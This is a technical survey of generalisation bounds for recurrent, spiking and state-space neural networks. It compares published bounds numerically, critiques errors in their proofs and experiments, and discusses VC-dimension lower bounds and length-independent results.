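Spiking neural networks imitate the pulses of biological neurons. Each neuron accumulates its inputs in a membrane potential $u$, which leaks away over time. When $u$ reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike, so its output jumps from 0 to 1, and the potential resets. Because of this jump, the activation has no Lipschitz constant. With a threshold of 1, potentials of 0.9999 and 1.0001 give different outputs, which may change how the next neurons respond.

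Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Spiking Neural Networks via Rademacher Complexity*, replace the all-or-nothing spike with the linear function $u/u_{\text{firing}}$, where $u_{\text{firing}}$ is the threshold, so the theorem applies to a smoothed network rather than the original spiking one. The linear function has Lipschitz constant $1/u_{\text{firing}}$. The proof then uses the potential's bounded variation, meaning that its rises and falls over a time interval of length $T$ have a finite total. The covering numbers of such curves can be bounded without counting weights.

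For $L$ layers of width $d_h$, the theorem gives a complexity that falls as $1/n$ and contains $d_h^{3/2}$. The printed formula cannot be right, because it subtracts a term of order $1/\sqrt n$ from one of order $1/n$ and so becomes negative for large $n$. Rademacher complexity is never negative. Redoing the minimisation in Dudley's integral reverses the signs and gives a leading term of order

$$\frac{N_f \sqrt{T}\; d_h^{3/4}}{\sqrt n} ,$$

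where $N_f$ limits the size of the network's output. A second sign also matters. The theorem gives $N_f$ a factor that shrinks exponentially with duration times depth, $e^{-TL}$, but the derivation in the appendix produces one that grows, $e^{TL/\tau_m}$, where $\tau_m$ is the time constant of the leak.

A deeper problem is that the covering argument counts the curves the potential can follow over time, while Rademacher complexity depends on the networks' outputs on $n$ different inputs. Two networks can produce the same curve on one input and different curves on another, so counting curves does not limit how many distinct networks there are on the whole sample. Even the corrected formula is not an established bound until a proof closes this gap.

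Zhang and Zhou also trained small spiking networks, with widths from 2 to 8 and depths from 2 to 16, on a memory task. The gap between test and training error fell as the networks became wider or deeper, and duration had no clear effect. They take the result for depth as support for the theorem but call their analysis relatively loose on width and duration. If the bound uses the growing exponential from the appendix, it no longer agrees with the experiment on depth either. They trained on the first 80% of a simulated time series and tested on the rest, so the experiment did not use the independent sequences that the theory assumes.

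Another way to deal with the jump is to let neurons fire at random, so that the probability of a spike can vary smoothly with the potential. Zhang and Zhou cite an earlier bound for such networks of order $C^L p_{\max}^{(L+1)/2}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the largest firing probability and $C$ depends on the weights. With three layers, reducing $p_{\max}$ from 1 to 0.1 makes this bound a hundred times smaller. Bounds based on the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class can label in every possible way, don't require a Lipschitz constant. According to Zhang and Zhou, Schmitt proved that this dimension grows almost linearly with the number of parameters for spiking networks.

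## The published bounds compared, on paper and on data

Several groups published generalisation bounds for the vanilla recurrent network between 2018 and 2024. All the bounds assume independent training sequences and limit some norm of the weights. They differ in the norm, the method of proof and the activation functions allowed, and these differences change the required amount of data by many orders of magnitude.

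### Noise in the weights

Zhang and colleagues use PAC-Bayes analysis, which ties the generalisation gap to the amount of random noise that the trained weights can tolerate. The method starts from a probability distribution over weights, the prior, which must not depend on the training data. After training, adding Gaussian noise turns the trained weights into a distribution as well. The bound contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. If the prior has mean zero and both distributions have standard deviation $\tau$ in every weight, the divergence is $\|w\|^2/(2\tau^2)$, where $\|w\|^2$ is the sum of all squared weights. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

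$$P(\text{error}) \le \hat R_\gamma + 4\sqrt{\frac{\|w\|^2/(2\tau^2) + \log(6n/\delta)}{n-1}},$$

where $\hat R_\gamma$ is the fraction of training sequences with a margin of at most $\gamma$. More noise gives a smaller bound, but with probability at least one half the noise must change every output by less than $\gamma/4$, whatever the input.

The Lipschitz constants determine how much noise the weights can have. In the running example, with width 64, 40 steps and $\beta = \gamma = 1$, $L_U$ is 780, so the noise in $U$ can have a spectral norm of up to about $1/(4 \times 780) = 0.0003$. A $64 \times 64$ matrix of independent Gaussian entries has a spectral norm of about $16\tau$, which limits $\tau$ to about 0.00002. For an orthogonal $U$, whose squared entries sum to 64, the divergence is then about $8 \times 10^{10}$. The square-root term falls to 1 only at about $10^{12}$ sequences, even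 ignoring the noise in $W$ and $V$.

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues covers ReLU networks in which all widths equal $d$. Up to constants and a smaller logarithmic term, its bound on the gap is

$$\frac{t\, B_x M_W M_V \max\{\beta^{t-1}, 1\}}{\gamma \sqrt n}\, \sqrt{d \log d}\; \sqrt{(t B_U)^2 + (B_W/M_W)^2 + (B_V/M_V)^2} .$$

The factor $\sqrt{d \log d}$ comes from the spectral norm of the noise matrices. The proof uses one noise level for all three matrices, which would put $t^2$ in front of all three squares under the last root. Giving each matrix its own noise level yields the printed formula.

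A PAC-Bayes prior is part of the proof and adds no assumptions about the network or the data. The theorem holds for all weights, however training found them. Cheng and colleagues nonetheless count the lack of a prior as an advantage of their own bound.

### Counting weights under a cap

The main theorem of Chen and colleagues is the volume count combined with the cap on a bounded hidden state. For tanh, the order of the gap is

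$$\frac{\sqrt p\; M_V \min\{\sqrt{d_h},\; M_W B_x c_t\}}{\gamma\sqrt n}\, \sqrt{\log(t\, c_t\, p\, n)} .$$

In the paper's summary for $\beta = 1$, the bound grows in proportion to $t$. The theorem is tighter, because its minimum stops growing at $\sqrt{d_h}$. For $\beta$ above 1, only the logarithm keeps growing with $t$ after that, which gives the factor of $\sqrt t$ found earlier.

They also state that a growth factor of about $1 + t^{-\alpha}$ gives a bound of order $t^\alpha$, for any fixed $\alpha > 0$. This is correct for $\alpha = 1$, where $c_t$ is less than $1.72\,t$. But for $\alpha = 1/2$ and 40 steps, $\beta$ is 1.16 and $c_t$ is about 2,200, compared with $t^\alpha = 6.3$, so only the cap keeps the bound small.

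The same paper contains two further bounds, one with (2,1) norms and one from a PAC-Bayes argument with Frobenius norms. Both contain $c_t$ as a plain factor and not just inside a logarithm. Chen and colleagues compared all their bounds with that of Zhang and colleagues on their network trained on Wikipedia text, leaving out common logarithmic factors. Their formulas give the following values before division by $\gamma\sqrt n$, with $M_W = M_V = 1$ and the reported norms of $U$:

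| Bound | Value |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, main theorem | $1.1 \times 10^4$ |
| Chen and colleagues, PAC-Bayes | at least $3 \times 10^{27}$ |
| Chen and colleagues, (2,1) norms | at least $5 \times 10^{27}$ |
| Zhang and colleagues | $4 \times 10^{29}$ |

The main theorem's bound is smaller by 23 orders of magnitude or more because it depends on the spectral norm of 2.68, raised to the power 56, only through a logarithm. It would still take more than 100 million sequences to bring the bound below 1 at $\gamma = 1$.

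### Row sums and the Fisher–Rao norm

Tu, He and Tao (2020), in *Understanding Generalization in Recurrent Neural Networks*, derive a bound for ReLU networks that contains no widths. They limit the matrix 1-norm of each transposed weight matrix, which is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the original matrix. We write $Q_U$, $Q_W$ and $Q_V$ for these limits.

Their other measure is the Fisher–Rao norm, originally defined as the root-mean-square value of $\langle w, \nabla \ell \rangle$, the inner product of the weights with the gradient of the loss. This is the rate at which the loss changes when all weights grow by the same percentage. In a ReLU network, an input that entered $k$ steps ago has passed through $W$ once, $U$ $k$ times and $V$ once, so multiplying every weight by $s$ multiplies that input's contribution to the output by $s^{k+2}$. The derivative at $s = 1$ is $k+2$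 times the contribution.

For the bound, Tu and colleagues use a version that ignores the activation function. It is the root-mean-square size of the largest coordinate of

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} (k+2)\, V U^k W x_{t-k} .$$

With one hidden unit, all weights equal to 1 and three inputs of 1, the linear network's output is $1 + 1 + 1 = 3$ and this sum is $2 + 3 + 4 = 9$. The norm therefore gives more weight to older inputs.

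The proof writes each ReLU as the identity plus a correction that removes the negative part. The network then becomes a linear network plus one correction per step. The Fisher–Rao norm controls the linear part and the row sums control the corrections. Let $X$ be the matrix whose $n$ columns are the training sequences, each stacked into one long vector, and let $\lambda$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the expected outer product of such a vector with itself. If $\Phi$ limits the Fisher–Rao norm, the complexity of the network's outputs is at most

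$$\frac{\Phi\, \|X\|_F}{n\sqrt{\lambda}} + \frac{Q_V Q_W \|X^\top\|_1}{n}\,\big(1 + 2Q_U + 3Q_U^2 + \dots + t\,Q_U^{t-1}\big).$$

The bracket is $b_{t+1}$ with $Q_U$ in place of $\beta$. As $t$ grows, it levels off if $Q_U$ is below 1 and grows exponentially if $Q_U$ is above 1. When $Q_U$ is exactly 1, it equals $t(t+1)/2$. The bound on the gap multiplies the whole expression by $4K/\gamma$ for $K$ classes.

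The first term falls as $1/\sqrt n$, since $\|X\|_F$ grows as $\sqrt n$, but the second does not fall. The norm $\|X^\top\|_1$ sums the absolute values of one coordinate at one time step over all $n$ sequences, so it grows in proportion to $n$ and cancels the division by $n$. If the largest average absolute value is 0.1, all row sums are 1 and there are 40 steps, the second term is 82 for any number of sequences. The term does not shrink because the proof bounds the corrections by their absolute values and does not use the cancellation between random signs. Tu et al. and Cheng et al. describe the term as of order $1/n$, which would be right only if $\|X^\top\|_1$ stayed fixed as the sample grew.

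The absence of explicit widths also helps less than it seems to. For the orthogonal matrix with entries of $\pm 1/8$, whose absolute row sums are 8, the bracket is about $8 \times 10^{36}$ after 40 steps.

*Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation* (Wei and Ma, 2019) gives bounds for feedforward and recurrent networks that depend on the norms of the hidden-layer activations and of the Jacobians (the matrices of derivatives between layers), both measured on the training data. When these norms are small, the bounds grow only polynomially with depth, even if the product of the weight norms is large.

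### The log(n)/n rate

Cheng and colleagues start from the sparsification count. For the ramp loss, their general bound on the complexity is of order

$$\frac{d \sqrt{\log d}\;\, \rho B_x B_V B_W \max\{c_t,\, \rho B_U b_t\}\; \log n}{\gamma\, n},$$

where $d$ is now the largest of the three widths. They present the rate $\log n / n$ as an improvement on the $1/\sqrt n$ of earlier work. At $n = 10{,}000$ it would make the bound a hundred times smaller than a rate of $\log n/\sqrt n$.

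Whether the proof contains an error depends on what $B_x$ means. If $B_x$ limits the length of each input vector, the proof omits the factor of $\sqrt n$, described earlier, that converts a per-sequence cover to the summed distance.

Some of the notation suggests that $x_t$ instead stands for the inputs of all $n$ sequences at step $t$, stacked in one matrix. For example, the corollary for bounded activations limits the hidden state to $b\sqrt{nd}$, which is right for $n$ stacked states but too large by a factor of $\sqrt n$ for a single one. On this reading, the cover already has the correct scale. But $n$ stacked vectors of length 1 have Frobenius norm $\sqrt n$, so $B_x$ grows with the sample size and contains the missing factor.

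Both readings lead to $\log n/\sqrt n$. The printed corollary also has this rate, since it contains $b\sqrt{nd}/n = b\sqrt{d/n}$ once the cap applies. A faster rate would conflict with the lower bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ that holds for any class with two networks whose losses differ. It also would not make the full generalisation bound shrink faster, because the confidence term $3C\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ falls only as $1/\sqrt n$.

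### The bounds side by side

The table shows how each bound depends on width and sequence length, leaving out logarithms of width and sample size. The power of width applies when the norms in the second column stay fixed.

| Bound | Limits on | Power of width | $\beta < 1$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta > 1$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | spectral and Frobenius norms | 1/2 | $t^2$ | $t^2$ | $t^2\beta^{t-1}$ | ReLU |
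| Chen and colleagues, main theorem | spectral norms | 1, or 3/2 under the cap | none | $t$, up to the cap | $\sqrt t$ | bounded, such as tanh |
| Tu and colleagues | row sums, Fisher–Rao norm | 0 | none | $t^2$ | $t\,Q_U^{t-1}$ | ReLU |
| Cheng and colleagues, general | Frobenius norms, $M_U$ | 1 | none | $t^2$ | $t\beta^{t-1}$ | Lipschitz, zero at zero |
| Cheng and colleagues, bounded | Frobenius norms, $M_U$ | 3/2 under the cap | none | $t$ under the cap | $t$ under the cap | bounded, such as tanh |

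For Tu and colleagues, the columns for $\beta$ refer to $Q_U$, and the growth shown is that of the second term. To allow orthogonal recurrent matrices, $B_U$ must be at least $\sqrt{d_h}$, which adds 1/2 to the power of width in the bounds of Zhang and colleagues and of Cheng and colleagues. The last row gives their corollary as published. The corollary caps the sensitivity terms without justification, and if the cap is removed, the growth for $\beta$ above 1 is still exponential.

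The constants in the proofs let us compare the bounds numerically. We again use the running example, with 40 steps, unit input norm, $\gamma = 1$ and an orthogonal matrix multiplied by $\beta$ as the recurrent matrix. We assume $W$ and $V$ have spectral and Frobenius norms of 1, the most favourable case. The table shows how many sequences it takes to bring each bound's complexity term down to 1. The width is 64 throughout, and the weight counts also use $d_x = 50$ and $d_y = 10$.

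| Bound | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Volume count with a single cover | $1.0 \times 10^6$ | $1.2 \times 10^6$ |
| Chen and colleagues, main theorem | $9 \times 10^{10}$ | $1 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Zhang and colleagues | $1 \times 10^{15}$ | $3 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Cheng and colleagues, general, with the factor $\sqrt n$ restored | $1 \times 10^{21}$ | $4 \times 10^{23}$ |

The last bound would appear to need only $1.7 \times 10^{10}$ sequences at $\beta = 1$ with the printed rate of $\log n / n$, fewer than the main theorem of Chen and colleagues needs. Restoring the missing factor moves it from best to worst among the published bounds in the table. The table omits the bound of Tu and colleagues because increasing the sample size does not reduce its second term.

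The bounds in the first two rows of the table use essentially the same cover. The gap between them comes from looser constants, Dudley's integral and the size of the output, which Chen and colleagues leave as a factor of 8 outside the logarithm.

### Penn Treebank, SST and SNLI

Cheng and colleagues evaluated the bounds on trained networks, using three collections of English text. Penn Treebank consists of newspaper articles, with 929,000 training words and a vocabulary of 10,000. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) has 215,154 phrases that human judges rated from negative to positive. The third collection was a random subset of the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,000 sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

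They trained single-layer networks with hidden widths of 32, 64 and 128, paired with input widths of 30, 50 and 100. The sequence length was 10, 20, 30 or 40 on Penn Treebank and 20 on the other two datasets. They computed complexity bounds for the ramp loss with $\gamma = 1$, using the norms of the trained matrices. The Penn Treebank sequences are pieces of one fixed text, so their number falls as they get longer, from 92,958 at length 10 to 23,239 at length 40. The theorems also require independent sequences, which these are not.

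Their own bound came out smallest in every row. With tanh, the next smallest was on average 13.80% larger. With ReLU, tested on Penn Treebank only, it was 3.01% larger. (The 18 percentages printed for tanh actually average 13.62%.) A few rows for width 32 on Penn Treebank show the pattern:

| Activation, $t$ | Tu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues, PAC-Bayes | Cheng and colleagues |
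|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, 10 | 11.78 | 12.30 | 9.23 | 8.42 |
| tanh, 40 | 26.66 | 14.29 | 10.22 | 9.21 |
| ReLU, 10 | 12.95 | 13.54 | – | 12.89 |
| ReLU, 20 | 25.78 | 21.43 | – | 20.57 |
| ReLU, 30 | 23.51 | 15.22 | – | 14.57 |

The values in the full tables run from about 8 to 40. For a loss between 0 and 1, the Rademacher complexity never exceeds 1/2, so they are all vacuous.

Cheng and colleagues do not state whether the values are logarithms, but their formula suggests that they are. For tanh, once the cap applies, the bound grows roughly as $t/\sqrt n$ if the norms stay the same. Going from 10 to 40 steps multiplies $t$ by four and divides $n$ by four, so the bound should rise about eightfold. The printed values rise by less than 10%, but if they are base-10 logarithms, the bounds themselves rise by factors of 6 to 7, close to the prediction. The smallest entry, 8.42, would then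 mean a bound of about 260 million. The percentages would be comparing logarithms, and the average difference for tanh would correspond to a factor of about 20.

The ReLU ranking may result from an error in a formula. Cheng and colleagues print the bound of Zhang and colleagues with $d\sqrt{\log d}$, whereas the theorem has $\sqrt{d \log d}$. If they used the printed formula in their calculation, they overstated that bound by a factor of $\sqrt d$, which is at least 5.7. Correcting this would reverse all twelve ReLU comparisons if the entries are plain numbers or natural logarithms, and at least eleven if they are base-10 logarithms.

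The doubt about $B_x$ also affects this comparison. If the calculation used the length of individual input vectors, the values for the ReLU bound of Cheng and colleagues are missing a factor of $\sqrt n$, which is between 152 and 305 in this experiment. Restoring it would be enough to make their bound looser than that of Zhang and colleagues in every row. If the calculation used the stacked norm, the values already include this factor.

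For tanh, the choice of competitor is the larger problem. The comparison uses the PAC-Bayes bound of Chen and colleagues instead of their main theorem, which applies to the same networks and gave a bound 23 orders of magnitude smaller in their own experiment. The tanh bound of Cheng and colleagues also relies on the unjustified cap on sensitivity. The comparison therefore does not establish which bound is tightest.

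Differences between training runs are also larger than those between the two closest bounds. For ReLU at width 32, the bound of Cheng and colleagues rises from 12.89 at 10 steps to 20.57 at 20, then drops to 14.57 at 30. A longer sequence alone could not lower the bound, so the norms of the separately trained networks must have differed considerably. The tables don't include training or test errors, so they cannot show whether any bound tracks the actual gap between training and test error.

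### Measured gaps

Zhang and colleagues report training and test perplexity for word prediction on Penn Treebank. The logarithm of perplexity is the average cross-entropy, so the logarithm of the ratio of test to training perplexity is the gap between test and training loss. Their Spectral-RNN keeps the singular values of $U$ close to 1.

| Network | Layers | Width | Training perplexity | Test perplexity | Gap in cross-entropy |
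|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 1 | 128 | 68.1 | 144.7 | 0.75 |
| LSTM | 1 | 128 | 69.1 | 130.7 | 0.64 |
| Spectral-RNN | 1 | 512 | 65.4 | 130.2 | 0.69 |
| Vanilla | 2 | 128 | 62.6 | 142.5 | 0.82 |
| LSTM | 2 | 128 | 26.1 | 122.7 | 1.55 |
| Spectral-RNN | 2 | 512 | 36.0 | 121.3 | 1.21 |

With one layer, the Spectral-RNN had a slightly smaller gap than the vanilla network, although it was four times as wide and had about twice as many weights. This fits the idea that controlling the spectral norm helps, but one run of each network is weak evidence. The two-layer LSTM had the largest gap but the second-lowest test perplexity, so ranking these networks by gap would be a poor guide to their performance on new text.

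The theorem's bound is far larger than these numbers. The networks were trained on about 3,100 sequences of 300 words each. For width 512, an orthogonal $U$ and all other norms equal to 1, the formula of Zhang and colleagues, without its constants, gives a bound of about 2 million on an error rate that cannot exceed 1. The experiment also departs from the theory because each batch of sequences started from the final hidden state of the previous one.

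On small data sets even the confidence term is large. Zhang and colleagues also classified time series from a public archive, including a set called ArrowHead with 36 labelled training sequences of length 251. At that sample size, with $\delta = 0.05$, the confidence term, which is the last term of the standard inequality, is 0.68 by itself. The Spectral-RNN still classified 80.0% of the test sequences correctly, compared with 50.9% for the vanilla network and 53.7% for the LSTM. But on another set, ECG200, all the recurrent networks they tested scored 64.0%.

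Tu and colleagues measured generalisation gaps on IMDB, a set of 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. They trained vanilla ReLU networks on sequences of 100 words, each word represented by 50 numbers, and added Gaussian noise to the inputs during training. The gap, averaged over five runs, shrank when they introduced noise and tended to grow again as they increased the noise.

Their theory predicts this shape. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma_\epsilon$ raises the smallest eigenvalue from $\lambda$ to $\lambda + \sigma_\epsilon^2$. On IMDB $\lambda$ was about 0.0004, so the factor $1/\sqrt\lambda$ is 50 without noise and 9.8 with $\sigma_\epsilon = 0.1$. The noise also adds a term to the bound that is proportional to the noise. With row sums of 1 and $\gamma = 1$, that term exceeds 30 at $\sigma_\epsilon = 0.1$, so the theory and the measurement agree only on the direction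 of the changes. The measurement may also have a simpler explanation. Tu and colleagues subtracted the training error on noisy inputs from the test error on clean ones. Noise that makes the training reviews harder to classify can shrink this difference without improving predictions on new reviews.

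## Why the bounds grow with sequence length, and when they need not

Every published bound compared in the last section grows with sequence length once the growth factor $\beta$ exceeds 1. This growth may come from a weakness in the proofs, which treat the network as $t$ separate layers. It may also be real, if a network with the same number of weights can represent more complex functions on longer sequences. Results from the 1990s suggest that the growth is real, but they use a complexity measure that does not depend on norms.

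### The VC dimension

A class of classifiers shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning one of two labels to each input, some classifier in the class produces those labels. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, the classifiers that label a number positive when it exceeds some threshold have VC dimension 1. They shatter any single number but no pair, because none of them can label the smaller number positive and the larger one negative. Linear classifiers with $t$ free coefficients and no constant term have VC dimension $t$.

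On the order of (VC dimension)$/\epsilon^2$ examples are enough to reach an excess risk of $\epsilon$ relative to the best classifier in the class. When the VC dimension is large, many examples can also be necessary. Suppose the class shatters $2m$ sequences, each sequence is labelled by a coin flip, and examples are drawn uniformly from the $2m$. After $m$ training examples, at least half of the sequences are still unseen, and no method can predict their labels better than chance. The expected error is therefore at least 1/4, even though some classifier in the class makes no errors. This argument applies to every training method that has to work on any data.

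Without an activation function, a recurrent network with one input coordinate and one output is a linear classifier whose $t$ coefficients $V U^k W$ depend on far fewer weights. In *Sample Complexity for Learning Recurrent Perceptron Mappings*, Dasgupta and Sontag show that its VC dimension grows only logarithmically with sequence length. For $d_h = 10$ and 10,000 steps, their formulas give a VC dimension between 90 and 711, compared with 10,000 if the coefficients could be chosen freely.

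Their lower limit comes from storing bits in the weights. Each hidden unit has its own recurrent weight $\lambda_i$ and no connection to the others, so the output is $\sum_i q(\lambda_i)$, where $q$ is the polynomial whose coefficients are the inputs. A polynomial with $t$ coefficients can take any chosen values at $t$ points, so each $\lambda_i$ can have about $t/d_h$ possible values, and the choice among them encodes $\log_2(t/d_h)$ bits. For each bit of each $\lambda_i$, there is an input sequence whose polynomial gives $\pm 1$ according to that bit and 0 at all values allowed for the other units. The network's output on that sequence is therefore the bit, and since the bits can be chosen freely, the network can produce any labelling of these sequences.

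Activation functions change the picture. Koiran and Sontag (1996), in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Recurrent Neural Networks*, give these orders of magnitude for networks with $p$ weights on long sequences, counting trainable initial states as weights:

| Activation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold (output 0 or 1) | $p\log(t/p)$ | $p^2 + p\log(pt)$ |
| Fixed nonlinear polynomial | $pt$ | $pt$ |
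| Piecewise polynomial, such as ReLU | $pt$ | $p^2t$ |
| Logistic sigmoid | $pt$ | $p^4t^2$ |

The upper bounds for ReLU and the sigmoid come from unrolling the network. Koiran and Sontag expected these bounds to be too conservative, since unrolling ignores weight sharing, and were surprised to find similar lower bounds.

For networks with real-valued outputs, the corresponding measure is the pseudo-dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that can each be given a threshold so that the networks can produce every pattern of outputs above and below those thresholds. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Recurrent Neural Networks with Application to Combinatorial Graph Problems* (Akpinar, Kratzwald and Feuerriegel, 2019) uses it to bound the number of training sequences that a ReLU network needs by order $d_h^4\,t/\epsilon^2$. The bound holds for weights of any size. Its constants are large,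 and at width 64, 40 steps and $\epsilon = 0.1$ it gives about $10^{15}$ sequences.

### Storing labels in the digits of a number

The proof of the lower bound of order $pt$ uses the hidden state to store a list of bits. The network starts with a number between 0 and 1 and doubles it at every step. If the result is at least 1, the network reads a 1 and subtracts 1. Otherwise it reads a 0. For 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary, the readings are 1, 0 and 1. A single stored number can therefore hold about as many labels as there are steps.

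Koiran and Sontag consider sequences with one nonzero entry, the integer $i$ at step $j$. Their network stores $m$ numbers and outputs bit $j$ of number $i$, so those bits can be chosen to produce any labelling of the sequences. With $14m + 2$ weights, the network shatters $m(t-2)$ sequences of length $t$. With 72 weights, it shatters 190 sequences of 40 steps, or 49,990 sequences of 10,000 steps.

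The network has threshold units, and replacing them with sigmoids can require very large weights. So one might hope that limits on the norms would stop the growth. They don't, as a small change to the encoding shows. Write each label as a base-4 digit, 1 for the label 0 and 3 for the label 1. The stored number $s$ is then below 1/2 if the next label is 0 and at least 3/4 if it is 1. The gap lets two ReLU units read the label exactly, as

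$$\text{ReLU}(4s-2) - \text{ReLU}(4s-3).$$

Multiplying $s$ by 4 and subtracting the current digit brings up the next digit. One unit holds $s$, two read the label, one checks whether the input pulse arrives at the same time, and one stores the answer. With these five hidden units, biases and an extra input that marks the first step, the network shatters $t-2$ sequences of length $t$, and no weight exceeds 16.

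At fixed width and norms, the VC dimension can therefore grow in proportion to $t$. The upper bound from the volume count grows at the same rate when $\beta$ is above 1. In *On the Role of Noise in the Sample Complexity of Learning Recurrent Neural Networks*, Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani (2023) extend the Koiran and Sontag result to the ramp loss. They show that learning sigmoid networks with unlimited weights takes at least order $pt/\epsilon^2$ sequences, so the growth is not caused by using a loss that ignores margins.

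### One network size for every continuous function

A theorem from June 2026 makes it less likely that a class could shatter artificial sequences with a single pulse yet be unable to fit ordinary inputs. *Recurrent neural networks approximate continuous functions* (Abadie, Hutter and Bölcskei, 2026) considers a ReLU network that receives a number $x$ between −1 and 1 at the first step and zeros afterwards. For every continuous function $f$ on that interval, the output of some such network converges to $f(x)$, uniformly in $x$, as the network keeps running. This network has at most 5,320 hidden units, whatever $f$ is, and no weight or bias exceeds $5(1 + \|f\|)$, where $\|f\|$ is the largest absolute value of $f$.

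The network here stays fixed and becomes more accurate only by running for more steps, whereas ordinary approximation theorems allow a larger network for each improvement. For $f(x) = x^2$, the error is at most $2 \cdot 2^{-t/216}$ from step 5,400 on, a bound that halves every 216 steps. Less smooth functions take much longer. For functions with slope at most 1, the error falls roughly as $1/t$, and Abadie and colleagues prove that no fixed limits on size and weights allow a faster rate for the whole class.

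The construction again stores information in digits. One part of the hidden state simulates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, which reads symbols from a tape. A bias supplies the tape as a single base-4 number, whose digits encode the coefficients of polynomials that approximate $f$ more and more closely. The other part evaluates each polynomial at $x$. A complicated target needs no more units than a simple one, because only the digits differ.

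A consequence for generalisation follows in a few steps. Take any $n$ distinct inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ between −1 and 1, and any pattern of signs $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_n$. Joining the points $(x_i, \varepsilon_i)$ with straight lines, and continuing flat at both ends, gives a continuous function with $\|f\| = 1$. The theorem supplies a network with all weights at most 10 whose output eventually stays within 1/2 of this function. There are only $2^n$ patterns, so there is a time by which all $2^n$ networks have come this close. At any length beyond that time, the class contains a network for every pattern, and its output at each $x_i$ has the right sign and a size of at least 1/2. Hence

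$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon \left[\, \sup_{f} \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \varepsilon_i f(x_i) \right] \ge \frac12 ,$$

however large $n$ is.

The class is bounded in every sense used so far. Its width is 5,320, and with entries of at most 10 the Frobenius norm of $U$ is at most 53,200. So no bound that depends only on width, norms and $n$, and falls to zero as $n$ grows, can hold at every length. To do so, a bound has to contain $t$ or restrict the class further. The construction relies on the class allowing $\beta$ far above 1, because every shift of the digits multiplies small differences by 4.

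### Limiting the growth factor

When $\beta$ is below 1, the sums $c_t$ and $b_t$ level off, and so does the volume count. The table shows how many sequences are needed to bring the complexity term down to 1 in the running example of width 64, using a single volume cover and an orthogonal matrix multiplied by $\beta$.

| Growth factor | 40 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.9$ | 0.9 million | 0.9 million |
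| $\beta = 1$ | 1.0 million | 1.8 million |
| $\beta = 1.1$ | 1.2 million | 67 million |

At $\beta = 1$, the number of sequences required still grows, but only logarithmically with their length. If the sequences are 250 times as long, 1.7 times as many are needed.

Stability in the sense of Miller and Hardt makes a long sequence nearly equivalent to a short one. If we restart the network from a zero state $k$ steps before the end, the difference from the true state is multiplied by at most $\beta$ at every step, so the final difference is at most $\beta^k$ times the largest possible state norm. With $\beta = 0.9$ and $M_W = B_x = 1$, that norm is at most 10, so the last 66 steps of a million-step sequence determine the final state to within 0.01.

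The condition $\beta < 1$ is stricter than necessary. State-space models, a family of sequence models designed for very long inputs, use a linear recurrence

$$h_k = U h_{k-1} + W x_k, \qquad y_k = V h_k + D x_k,$$

and apply a nonlinear function to $y_k$ at each step separately, where $D$ is one more weight matrix. The recurrence is stable if every eigenvalue of $U$ is below 1 in absolute value. Rácz, Petreczky and Daróczy (2024), in *Length independent generalization bounds for deep SSM architectures*, bound the complexity of stacks of such blocks using two norms from control theory:

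$$\|\Sigma\|_1 = \max_i \Big( \|D_i\|_1 + \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \|V_i U^k W\|_1 \Big), \qquad \|\Sigma\|_2 = \sqrt{\|D\|_F^2 + \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \|V U^k W\|_F^2}\,.$$

Here $D_i$ and $V_i$ are the $i$-th rows of $D$ and $V$, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ on the right is the sum of absolute values. The first is the system's $\ell_1$ norm, and the second is its $H_2$ norm.

For a single unit with recurrent weight 0.9, $V = W = 1$ and $D = 0$, the norms are $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ and $1/\sqrt{1-0.81} = 2.3$. These are the worst-case and root-mean-square hidden states found earlier for the same unit. The norms also handle the matrix that defeated the spectral norm,

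$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix are both 0 and its square is the zero matrix, so the sums stop after two terms. When $V$ and $W$ are the identity, the norms are 3 and $\sqrt 6 \approx 2.4$, whereas the spectral bound on the state was about $10^{12}$.

The proof does not count weights. Write $S$ for the linear map from an input sequence to the outputs. Linearity lets the random signs pass through it, $\sum_i \varepsilon_i S(X_i) = S\big(\sum_i \varepsilon_i X_i\big)$, so the largest output is at most $\|\Sigma\|_2$ times the length of the signed sum of inputs. If every whole input sequence has Euclidean length at most $K_x$, that sum has an average length of at most $K_x\sqrt n$. The nonlinear parts and further blocks multiply this by constants, and the bound on the gap is

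$$\frac{L_\ell\,(\mu K_x + c)}{\sqrt n} + K_\ell \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{n}} ,$$

where $L_\ell$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, $K_\ell$ its largest value, and $c$ a constant that comes from biases. The constant $\mu$ contains a factor for each block. If the system norms are 10 and each block adds its input back to its output, the factor is 11, so three blocks already give 1,331.

The formula does not contain $t$, but $K_x$, which bounds the norm of the whole input sequence, can grow with $t$. If each of the $t$ input vectors has Euclidean norm 1, the whole sequence has norm $\sqrt t$, and the number of sequences required grows in proportion to $t$. Rácz and colleagues call this bound a standard assumption because people usually normalise their data, but normalising each step does not keep $K_x$ constant as $t$ grows. For a single linear block, most of this growth can be avoided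 by measuring the signed sum by its largest coordinate and using the $\ell_1$ norm in place of the $H_2$ norm. The factor $\sqrt t$ then becomes $\sqrt{2\log(2td_x)}$. For 10,000 steps and 50 input coordinates, that is 5.3 instead of 100.

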